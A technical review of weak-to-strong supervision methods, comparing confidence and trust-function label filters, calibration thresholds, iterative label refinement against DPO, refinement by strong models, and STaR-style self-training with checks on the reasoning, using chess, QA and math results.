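In the newer chess experiments, filtering the labels improved the largest student far more than adding steps to the chain did. The operator doesn't know the right answers, so a filter has to use some other sign of which labels are wrong, and the easiest to obtain is the supervisor's confidence in its labels.

### Keeping the most confident labels

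Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labelled most confidently. Choosing within each class stops the filter from filling the training set with whichever class the supervisor labels more confidently.

The labels' confidence was usually well calibrated in their data, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.9 were right about 90% of the time. Yet in both the language tasks and chess, the filter helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they were about 70% to 80% accurate.

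A filter gives up examples to get cleaner labels, and a rough calculation suggests that this helps only when the full set is noisy enough. For the averaging classifier that Das and colleagues analysed, the value of n labels with a share p of random errors grows with n(1 − 2p)². A filter that keeps a tenth of the labels, all of them correct, therefore helps only if (1 − 2p)² is below 0.1 for the full set, which means an accuracy below about 66%. For a filter that keeps a fifth, the limit is about 72%. Real errors aren't random, so the close match with the experiments is partly luck.

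Recent work in other fields has mostly found the same. *StreamHear* (2026), a speech recognition paper, compared training on the most confident 25%, 50% and 75% of machine-made transcripts with training on all of them. On one set of recordings, the word error rate fell steadily from 6.92% to 6.63% as the share grew. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026), filtering the labels lowered the average score from 56.2 to 55.7. The filter dropped 30% of the labels at first and 10% later. It helped on only one of five tasks, the one with the worst starting model, and that gain was small enough to be chance.

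A confidence filter can keep very accurate labels that do little to improve the student. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), labels with a confidence of at least 0.95 were 95% to 98% correct, but adding them brought no consistent gain over further training on the original labels. Most of these labels were for photos of distinctive skies that the model could already classify, while the ambiguous mixed clouds fell below the threshold.

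Another option is to keep every label but give the doubtful ones less weight. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) compares this with dropping the doubtful examples. Dropping is more stable because it leaves the training method unchanged. Weighting preserves all the information but may slow learning.

### How a trust function works

A model can give a high probability to a wrong answer, so its confidence may miss the very errors a filter should catch. Uzunoğlu and colleagues look for a better sign inside the model. They define a trust function as any rule that gives each weak label a score from 0 to 1, an estimate of the probability that the label is right. Theirs is a small neural network, and they use it in four steps:

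1. The supervisor answers questions with known answers. For each one, the program saves the numbers in the supervisor's last layer at the final piece of text it wrote, and marks the answer right or wrong.
2. The small network learns to predict these marks from the saved numbers.
3. The supervisor answers the unlabelled questions, and the network scores every answer.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

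The network adds little computation, because the supervisor already computes the network's inputs when it produces its labels. For chess, the network has four layers and reads 1,024 numbers per label from the smallest Qwen3 model.

Where the network reads makes a large difference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. On chess puzzles, reading at the final piece of the answer gave 0.96, compared with 0.77 for averaging over the whole answer and 0.74 for reading at the final piece of the question. The question gave a lower AUC perhaps because the numbers at that point can reflect how hard the puzzle is but not which move the model will write.

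With a supervisor that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, students trained on labels chosen by the trust function usually did better than those trained on labels chosen by confidence. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1% with the trust function, 37.5% with the confidence filter and 38.1% with no filter. Filtering by the confidence that the supervisor stated in words gave 33.4%. The 4-billion-parameter student was an exception, reaching 36.9% with the confidence filter, 35.4% with the trust function and 27.0% with no filter. Based on the 2023 finding, one would expect a confidence filter to help with labels this poor.

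### The filtered chess chain

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then applied the filter at every step of a chain. The table shows results for the largest student, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. Each version was trained on 50,000 puzzles.

| Source of the final student's labels | No filter | Trust function |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, one step | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| 8-billion model, one step | not reported | 46.1% |
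| Chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers to random puzzles | 40.0% | – |

The filter added 6.0 points in one step and 9.1 points in the chain. The chain added 1.0 point without the filter and 4.1 with it. About half of those 4.1 points came from using a larger model as the final labeller, since an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been through the chain already produced a student that scored 46.1%. The rest came from the chain training the final labeller better.

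The trust function removed most of the smallest model's mistakes before they could reach the larger models in the chain. About 95% of the labels it kept were correct.

Filtering this strictly requires a very large pool of unlabelled questions. A supervisor that is right 6.9% of the time would have to answer about 690,000 puzzles to supply 47,600 correct labels. The unfiltered student trained on 50,000 random answers, about 3,450 of which would be correct at that rate. Both students trained on the same number of examples, but the filtered examples came from a much larger pool. Chess puzzles are plentiful enough to filter this way, but someone with 5,000 legal documents to label would have too few left after discarding nine labels in ten.

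### How filtered labels can beat correct answers

Uzunoğlu and colleagues investigated why a student could learn more from a weak model's filtered labels than from correct answers. They trained students in one step on either the supervisor's moves or the official Lichess answers.

| Puzzles and labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, supervisor's moves | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
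| Easier puzzles, supervisor's moves | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Random puzzles, official answers | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, official answers | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Filtered puzzles, supervisor's moves | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

(The paper gives the largest student's accuracy with official answers as 39.9% in this comparison and 40.0% in the chain.)

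One possible reason is that the filter favours easier puzzles. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by how well people do on it, and the filtered puzzles had lower ratings than random ones. To test this explanation, the researchers built a training set with the same mix of ratings but without selecting for correct labels. Training on it improved the two smaller students by 2.7 points each and made the two larger ones slightly worse, so easier puzzles alone can't explain the largest student's gain. But most of the labels in this set were wrong, so the test doesn't show how much a large student would gain from easy puzzles with correct answers.

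The filter also keeps some good moves that the dataset counts as wrong. Lichess lists a single solution even when several moves give immediate checkmate, and about two-thirds of the moves in this analysis led to a winning mate. Replacing the filtered labels with official answers changed 4.7% of them and lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. The unofficial moves seem to help a little, which is surprising because the test accepts only official answers.

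For the largest student, the choice of puzzles accounted for 3.7 of the 4.2 points gained by using the filtered labels. When trained with official answers, it scored 43.6% using the filtered puzzles and 39.9% using random ones. The 4-billion and 8-billion students, however, scored about a point lower with the filtered puzzles than with random ones when both sets had official answers. The evidence that selection helps in general therefore comes mainly from one model size.

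Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the examples kept by the filter push the student's weights in more similar directions during training, which they suggest makes learning more stable. This similarity could also result simply from choosing puzzles that resemble one another, and they did not test whether it causes the higher accuracy.

### Why 40% is not a ceiling

By the usual formula, the filtered chain has a PGR of (48.2 − 6.9) ÷ (40.0 − 6.9), or 1.25. The value is above 1 because the student beat the supposed strong ceiling, which here is the accuracy of a student that saw 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles once each. Someone with correct answers for the whole pool could choose the puzzles more carefully or use more of them. The same student reached 43.6% with official answers, which is also above that ceiling.

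The baseline also depends unexpectedly on the size of the training set. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 38.7% with 25,000 correct answers but only 36.3% with 50,000. With filtered labels, it reached 33.5% and 35.4%, so it trailed the baseline by about five points at the smaller size and one point at the larger.

Such swings make differences of one or two points hard to interpret. The significance test compares the puzzles that only one of the two students solves. It accounts for luck in the choice of test puzzles, but not for differences that might come from training the same student again. The largest student's lead over the correct-answer baseline is wide enough to take seriously, but that baseline is only one way of using correct answers.

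### Weaker results with OLMo2

The trust function did much less for the OLMo2 models on chess. It raised the 13-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 38.3% to 41.5%, and PGR from 0.38 to 0.50. The confidence filter did almost as well, at 40.7%, while training on correct answers gave 54.5%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the trust function's result as a "recovery" of 76% because they measure from the untrained student's score of zero, not from the supervisor's accuracy.

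The remaining 13 points are more likely due to the supervisor's limited ability than to wrong labels, because 93% of the labels the filter kept were correct, almost as many as with Qwen3. The supervisor can supply correct labels only for puzzles it can solve, and those may not teach the student to solve harder ones. Burns and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

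On tasks other than chess, training on filtered labels came closer to matching training on correct answers. The same OLMo2 student averaged 74.7% across five multiple-choice datasets with unfiltered labels, 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with correct answers. In a mathematics test, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model supervised Llama 3.1 8B. Training on unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while the 500 most trusted labels raised it to 51.1% and correct answers raised it to 51.7%.

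For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the correct answers to count how many labels were right, then kept that many labels, up to 2,000. This makes the comparison between filters fair, but an operator without the answers needs another way to decide how many labels to keep.

### Setting the threshold

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small set of labelled examples from the target task, called a calibration set. For a given trust score, the operator counts the errors among the calibration examples that score at least that high, then adds a margin for sampling luck:

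upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of calibration examples above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than the bound. The operator chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the acceptable error rate, because that keeps the most labels.

Suppose 500 calibration examples score above the threshold and 20 of their labels are wrong, an error rate of 4%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the margin is √(3.0 ÷ 1,000), or about 5.5%. The upper bound is therefore about 9.5%, which would satisfy a limit of 10%.

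The 500 examples must all score above the threshold. If only 16% of examples score that high, the operator needs correct answers for about 3,100 to get 500. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the rule on chess with 3,000 calibration puzzles, an error limit of 10% and a δ of 0.1. The resulting threshold of 0.895 kept 16.1% of the unlabelled pool, and fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong. A supervisor that was right on only 6.9% of the pool couldn't supply that many correct labels, so this test must have used more accurate labels.

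The formula holds for a threshold the operator fixes in advance. If the operator tries many thresholds and chooses one that passes, it is more likely to have passed by chance. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, the bound in the example rises from 9.5% to 11.7% and no longer meets the limit. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected for all 3,000 possible thresholds in their test, the lowest bound was about 15.1%, so none passed. Their published threshold therefore does not include the correction.

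To fix this, they suggest either trying fewer thresholds, such as 100, or choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and calculating the bound on the other. The formula is also cautious because it works for any error rate. An exact binomial calculation for 20 errors in 500 gives an upper bound of just under 6%, so it would allow a lower threshold or a smaller calibration set.

The calibration examples need to be a random sample of the target task, since easy questions would make the labels look more accurate than they are. The bound also covers only the average error rate, so a systematic error can go unnoticed.

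### Using the student's answer where it seems to know

Dropping a doubtful label also removes the question from the training data, and the student may have been able to answer it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses the student's own answer as the label when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer. Otherwise, it keeps the supervisor's label with a small adjustment. In its tests, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. For longer answers, one can instead compare the old and new text to decide whether to replace the label.

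The classifier estimates P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". To train it, the student answers questions from another dataset with known answers, and the program marks each response right or wrong. The student learns to predict those marks through an extra output in the same training run as it learns the task, and the two objectives have equal weight.

If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student's answer becomes the label. Below that, the program adjusts the weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch:

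new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the batch's labels

Questions that the student represents similarly get more weight in the average. If the weak label is 0.3 and the average is 0.8, the new label is 0.35. The adjustment can change which answer a label favours only if the label was between about 0.44 and 0.56, so most corrections have to come from the student's own answers.

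The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 14B students on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions that need common sense (CosmosQA).

| Task and supervisor | Supervisor | Weak labels | Confidence loss | Selective method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
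| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| SciQ, Qwen 1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ, Qwen 1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA, Qwen 1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method had the highest accuracy in all six cases, usually about one point above the best of six other methods. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor, while the selective method improved on it by 3.7 points.

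Part of the selective student's advantage comes from extra data, because it also trained on ARC, a dataset of science exam questions with correct answers, and the other methods didn't use it. As a check, Lang and colleagues trained a student that had the same ARC data but always used the weak labels. With the Qwen supervisor, the ARC data alone accounted for about three-quarters of the selective student's gain over ordinary training on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Choosing labels selectively added the remaining 0.6 to 1.6 points.

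A fixed threshold of 0.8 also doesn't adjust for how reliable the supervisor is on the same question. If the student has an 80% chance of being right and the supervisor a 90% chance, replacing the supervisor's labels makes them less accurate on average. An operator with a fairly accurate supervisor should therefore set the threshold higher.

The classifier may have learned to judge whether the proposed answer is true instead of whether the student can judge it. In the six example scores that Lang and colleagues publish, the three high scores all go to correct answers, and the three low ones go to near misses, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples prove little, but they are consistent with this problem. If the classifier does behave this way, most of the labels taken from the student would be "correct", and the training set would become unbalanced. Counting the "correct" and "incorrect"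 labels above the threshold would reveal this.

### Trusted labels and transfer to new tasks

Both methods need questions with known answers. In chess tests, a trust function trained on 100 labelled puzzles had an AUC of 0.76, which rose to 0.84 with 1,000 puzzles, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used another 10,000 correct answers to teach the supervisor to write valid moves, and setting a threshold takes a few thousand more. Each model in a chain needs its own trust function, because models differ in how they represent answers internally. An operator with 50,000 correct answers can also train the student on them directly, and the largest model scored 40.0% when trained this way.

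Less new labelling is needed if the trusted labels can come from a different task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and applied it to five other question sets. Its average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for trust functions trained on the much smaller number of labels available in each set.

That average probably overstates how well the method transfers. On three of the five sets, the AUC was at least 0.997, although the supervisor answered only 39% to 63% of the test questions correctly. Scores this high suggest that the MMLU training data included some of the same questions. On the other two sets, the AUC was 0.85 and 0.76. A trust function from chess did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.56.

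P(IK) also transfers best between similar tasks. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on ARC and tested it on five other datasets:

| Test data | Classifier trained on the same data | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The figures are AUC values, so the ARC classifier was no better than chance at predicting which mathematics problems the student could solve. Before using either method on a new task, an operator needs enough correct answers from that task to measure the method's AUC on it.

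If a person supplies the first labels, P(IK) would work from the start because it depends only on the student. A trust function needs the labelling model's internal numbers, so it can't score human labels and could be used only from the second step of a chain onwards, when a model does the labelling.

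## Relabelling free-form answers and demonstrations

A demonstration, which is a complete written answer to a question or instruction, is harder to mark than a chess move, which either matches the listed answer or doesn't. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked paid workers to write each demonstration in a minute or two. One worker who had to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. A student trained on this answer learns something false, but the answer's grammar and tone don't reveal the mistake.

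Two free-form answers can be worded differently and both be right, so a difference between the student's answer and the supervisor's doesn't show that one of them is wrong. Nearly every pair of answers will differ, and someone has to read both to find out whether the difference matters. Target mixing also has no simple equivalent for free-form text, because two explanations can't be averaged with weights of 75% and 25%.

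The student's probabilities are less useful for relabelling free-form answers than for relabelling classes. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer has a probability of about 0.005 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so the shorter one looks almost 200 times as likely. Averaging over the length removes this bias but favours stock phrases, which are easy to predict. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer. If a student gives 60% of its probability to the right answer, spread evenly over ten wordings, and 40% to a single wrong sentence, the wrong sentence is the most probable text because each right wording gets only 6%.

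### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues avoid these problems by having the supervisor compare answers. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, so a person who writes poor demonstrations may still be a useful judge. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained student on each half.
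3. Have each copy write new answers to the questions in the half it didn't train on.
4. Show the supervisor the old and new answers to each question and ask which is better.
5. Replace the old answers that lost, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset. If more new answers won, use the ones about which the supervisor was most confident.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the whole updated dataset.

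The two halves serve the same purpose as the held-out folds in self-training. In most of the experiments, the supervisor was a small language model. The researchers trained it on correct answers to half of the questions and had it write demonstrations for the rest. The judge was a second copy of the small model, trained to pick the correct answer over one written by a partly trained version of that model.

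| Task | Supervisor and student | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B; Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B | Final number matches |
| Database queries (BIRD) | Gemma 2B and Llama 3 70B | Query returns the right result |
| Following safe instructions and refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B | GPT-4o compares the answer with a reference |

The researchers gave the judge only pairs of answers that differed in substance. For mathematics and queries, the final number or result had to differ. For instructions, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and kept the half of the pairs whose lists were furthest apart.

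### One round in numbers

An invented example shows how the judge's accuracy determines the gain. Suppose 600 of 1,000 demonstrations are right. The student's new answers correct 200 of the 400 wrong ones and would spoil 100 of the 600 right ones. In the other 700 cases, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the judge's choice doesn't affect accuracy. If the judge picks the right answer in a share j of the 300 cases that matter, then:

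change in right answers = 200j − 100(1 − j)

| Judge's accuracy | Corrections accepted | Mistakes accepted | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 70 | 590 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 650 |
| 60% | 120 | 40 | 680 |
| 70% | 140 | 30 | 710 |
| 90% | 180 | 10 | 770 |
| No judge, accept everything | 200 | 100 | 700 |

Ye and colleagues' condition for improvement is that the judge chooses the better answer more than half the time. That threshold is exact when corrections and mistakes are equally common among the new answers. Here corrections are twice as common as mistakes, so any accuracy above one-third helps. If mistakes were twice as common as corrections, the judge would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

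The 15% limit slows this down. Suppose the judge is 70% accurate and also accepts 100 new answers that replace one wrong answer with another. It accepts 270 changes in total, but only 150 go into the dataset. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the number of right answers rises to about 661 instead of 710. If it is more confident when it is right, the limit removes bad changes first. In tests on mathematics, a 5% limit made progress too slow to be useful, while much higher limits made the results less stable.

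In the table, accepting every new answer does better than using a judge with 60% accuracy, but the experiments found the opposite. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations in each round without using the judge, performance fell on every task. The students were more accurate than the demonstrations they had learned from, so the table's arithmetic must omit some other factor. The researchers suggest model collapse, a decline that can follow when models train on unchecked output from other models. Alternatively, some new answers may have been worse in ways that counting correct final answers does not capture.

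### Comparison with direct preference optimization

Developers usually use comparisons between answers to train the model directly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the student writes pairs of answers, the judge picks one from each pair, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the student near its starting point. Ye and colleagues used the same kind of supervisor for DPO and ILR, and started both from a student trained on the unreliable demonstrations.

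ILR did better in all four pairings of task and models. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics with the 2-billion-parameter supervisor and 7-billion-parameter student. It includes the DPO variant that held up best over four rounds, which was designed to tolerate wrong comparisons.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
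| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Noise-tolerant DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

The difference is small after one round and grows over later rounds because DPO gets worse with repetition. The researchers also added parts of ILR to DPO, such as answers from models trained on separate halves of the data, but no variant got above 36.3% in any round.

Their explanation is overoptimization. A weak judge's preferences match the real goal only roughly, so a student optimized far enough for them starts to win comparisons with worse answers. A high β prevents this by keeping the student close to its starting point, but that model has already learned the supervisor's errors, and correcting them takes a larger change than a high β allows. ILR avoids this conflict by restarting from the pretrained model in every round. After one round, ILR students had moved much further from the first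 student than DPO students had.

When a perfect judge checked answers against the ground truth, DPO improved the student and worked best with a low β, which supports this account. The problem is therefore the combination of DPO with unreliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which many developers use instead of DPO.

### A test with people short of time

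To check whether the result held with human errors, the researchers recruited online workers to write demonstrations for 1,000 everyday instructions. Each worker wrote 15 answers. In other tasks, workers compared 50 pairs of answers, at 30 to 60 seconds per pair. The student was Llama 3 70B, and each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. ILR's limit on replacements was 10%, the best of three values tried in the first round.

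ILR improved quickly and in both rounds. DPO improved slowly with a high β, and with a low β it improved at first and then levelled off. In each round, workers preferred the new answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions, including the one about random forests. They chose new answers less often in the second round, which may be because the student produced fewer real improvements or because its answers became harder for hurried workers to judge.

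The results most resembled those of the model experiments with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing answers to everyday instructions is fairly easy even under time pressure. The study therefore supports ILR for supervisors who write badly but judge well. It provides less evidence about supervisors who can do neither well, which is the situation that motivates weak supervision. GPT-4o scored the final students, and the human demonstrations were generally shorter than answers written by GPT-4, so a preference for longer answers could account for some of the gain.

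### Letting the strong model rewrite the answers

ILR needs a supervisor who can tell a better answer from a worse one. The refinement method in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) does not need this comparison. Before fine-tuning the strong model, it prompts the model with a few weakly labelled questions and answers, followed by another question. The strong model writes a new answer to that question. The method repeats this for the rest of the dataset, then fine-tunes the strong model on the new answers.

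They tested this by teaching a model to talk like a pirate, which separates an answer's style from its accuracy. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B named John Wayne in fluent pirate talk. GPT-3.5 Turbo, after seeing other weak answers as examples, copied their pirate talk but used its own knowledge to correctly name Paul Newman.

Training directly on the weak answers passes on both their style and their mistakes. Before training on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo could list words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterwards, it wrote in pirate talk that it would be "instructin'" the user and gave no rhymes.

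In theory, refinement works because the strong model uses the examples to infer which of its ways of answering the user wants. Under the assumptions of the 2024 paper, the chance that it picks the wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If the weak supervisor's errors are consistent, the rate is proportional to the square of how closely its answers match the intended pattern, so halving the match quadruples the number of examples needed. The analysis also assumes that the weak supervisor's mistakes never resemble one of the strong model's other ways of answering. If the demonstrations contained errors that matched a common misconception, the strong model could imitate the misconception instead.

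### A chain ending in GPT-4o mini

Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with a chain in which a weak model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. They also wanted to include the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues but could not change the training objective of OpenAI's models, so as a substitute they gave every training question two answers, one from the weak model and one from the untrained strong model.

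The tests were 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for style. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini, with content first and style second.

| Test and supervisor | Refinement | Chain | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
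| TruthfulQA, Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| TruthfulQA, Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 2 7B | 8.08 / 6.71 | 6.14 / 8.65 | 8.58 / 2.42 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemma 2B | 8.12 / 6.26 | 7.03 / 8.31 | 8.33 / 3.14 |
| AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B | 8.26 / 5.74 | 4.59 / 7.30 | 8.26 / 2.74 |
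| AlpacaEval, Falcon 7B | 8.20 / 4.10 | 3.19 / 3.66 | 7.41 / 2.84 |

On TruthfulQA, refinement and the chain both averaged 7.3 for style, but refinement averaged 7.3 for content and the chain 3.8. On AlpacaEval, the chain scored higher for style (7.0 against 5.7) but much lower for content (5.2 against 8.2). Training on both answers kept the content but usually lost the style, unsurprisingly, since half of the training answers were not in pirate talk. This is weak evidence about the real confidence loss, which mixes probabilities and follows the student's predictions as they change.

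Comparison with the chess results helps explain the chain's poor content scores. In chess, each student had to learn to find better moves, and more accurate labels helped. Here, GPT-4o mini could already answer most of the questions better than the weak models and needed to learn only a new style. Through the chain, it also learned mistakes that GPT-3.5 Turbo had copied from the weak models.

Mathematics is a harder test of refinement, because the supervisor has to teach more than style. The weak models were trained on correct solutions, then wrote solutions for the strong model. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on these often made it substantially worse, while training it on refined solutions improved it. For GPT-4o mini, refinement again beat direct training but improved little on the untrained model. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if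 the student beats its own untrained version, which is a stricter standard than beating the supervisor.

### Why refined labels stay biased

An overlapping team later asked whether refinement is the best possible method. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their model of the problem, the error of both direct weak training and refinement does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, and they describe a procedure whose error does.

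The result assumes that the strong model's answers are a mixture of hidden ways of answering, called latent concepts. The ideal trained model would use the same concepts with the same skill, but in different proportions. For example, it would always use the pirate voice, which the strong model almost never uses. The result also assumes that the questions come from the same distribution before and after training, that the weak model is less accurate within each concept, and that nobody sees a correct answer from the ideal model.

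Some labels stay wrong however many answers the strong model rewrites, because a few examples in the prompt leave it unsure which voice to use. Suppose it normally uses an ordinary voice 90% of the time and a pirate voice 10% of the time, and each weak example is three times as likely in the pirate voice as in the ordinary one. After four examples, the odds of a pirate are 3⁴ ÷ 9, or 9 to 1, so one new label in ten is in the ordinary voice, whether the model rewrites a hundred answers or a million. With eight examples, the odds rise to 729 to 1. But if the supervisor imitates a pirate poorly and each example is only 1.5 times as likely in the pirate voice, eight examples give odds of just 2.8 to 1, and about a quarter of the labels are in the wrong voice. The 2024 theorem describes how this error falls as the prompt gets longer, while the 2025 theorem concerns the error that remains when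 only the dataset grows.

The better procedure identifies the separate concepts in each model's answers and matches them up. It then takes the proportions from the weak model and the content from the strong one. The data must be sufficient to tell the concepts apart, and the weak model's version of each concept must resemble the strong model's version more than it resembles any of the strong model's other concepts.

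Somerstep and colleagues tried a simple form of this on the pirate task with GPT-4o mini. They took answers from a strong model that used both voices, sorted them into clusters, and trained the model on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The model learned the voice without losing accuracy, whereas refinement kept the accuracy but did not fully transfer the voice. The test favours the procedure, because the strong model was already producing the desired kind of answer. For a task such as mathematical reasoning, nobody knows how to identify the hidden concepts, and the researchers call their procedure idealized. On GSM8K, they could only compare refinement with training GPT-3.5 Turbo on answers from the stronger GPT-4o, and refinement did worse.

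### Self-training with a check on the answer

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so a model can be trained on its own solutions without a judge. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a model questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process.

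A model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so the researchers gave it a second attempt at them. They told the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and then trained it on the reasoning with the hint removed. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5% with hints, 68.8% without them, and 60.0% when trained to give answers with no reasoning. On school mathematics, the hints made little difference, and accuracy was 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

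In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up the idea with Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. They kept solutions that matched an answer key or passed a set of software tests, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems did not dominate. Accuracy on mathematics rose by about six points. It reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, so the better solutions from later rounds helped more than extra solutions from the first model. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round and performance fell in the second, probably because the model had overfitted to a small set of problems.

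Singh and colleagues write the distribution of the training solutions after filtering as:

new probability of a solution ∝ check result × student's probability of that solution

The check result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a student that solves a problem 30% of the time trains only on its solutions with the right answer. The student could not have made that selection alone, because identifying the correct solutions requires the answer key. Without the check, the training distribution would be the same as the student's own output distribution, so a perfect fit would change nothing.

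A weak supervisor can provide the same information less reliably. If 30% of solutions are right, and a judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the share of right solutions among those it accepts is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the share stays at 30%, however strict the judge is.

### What a right answer can hide

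Checking only the final answer lets in bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that the problem is worse with yes-or-no questions. They found that sampling more varied solutions produced more of these lucky answers and worse models, so they preferred hints. Singh and colleagues found that hints substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, so they chose varied samples instead. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several later versions that also sample repeatedly without hints. Keeping only successes may also make a model's confidence less reliable, which *EpiCaR* (2026) reports often happens with STaR. An operator who plans to filter later labels by confidence should check for this.

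Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, adds checks on the reasoning. A program recalculates the arithmetic in each solution, looks for quantities that change without explanation, and rejects impossible values such as a negative number of people. In one example, a solution includes the false step 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer of 45. The arithmetic check rejects this solution, which would pass if only the final answer were checked. About 34% of the first round's solutions with correct answers failed at least one of the new checks.

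| Solutions kept for training | Before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
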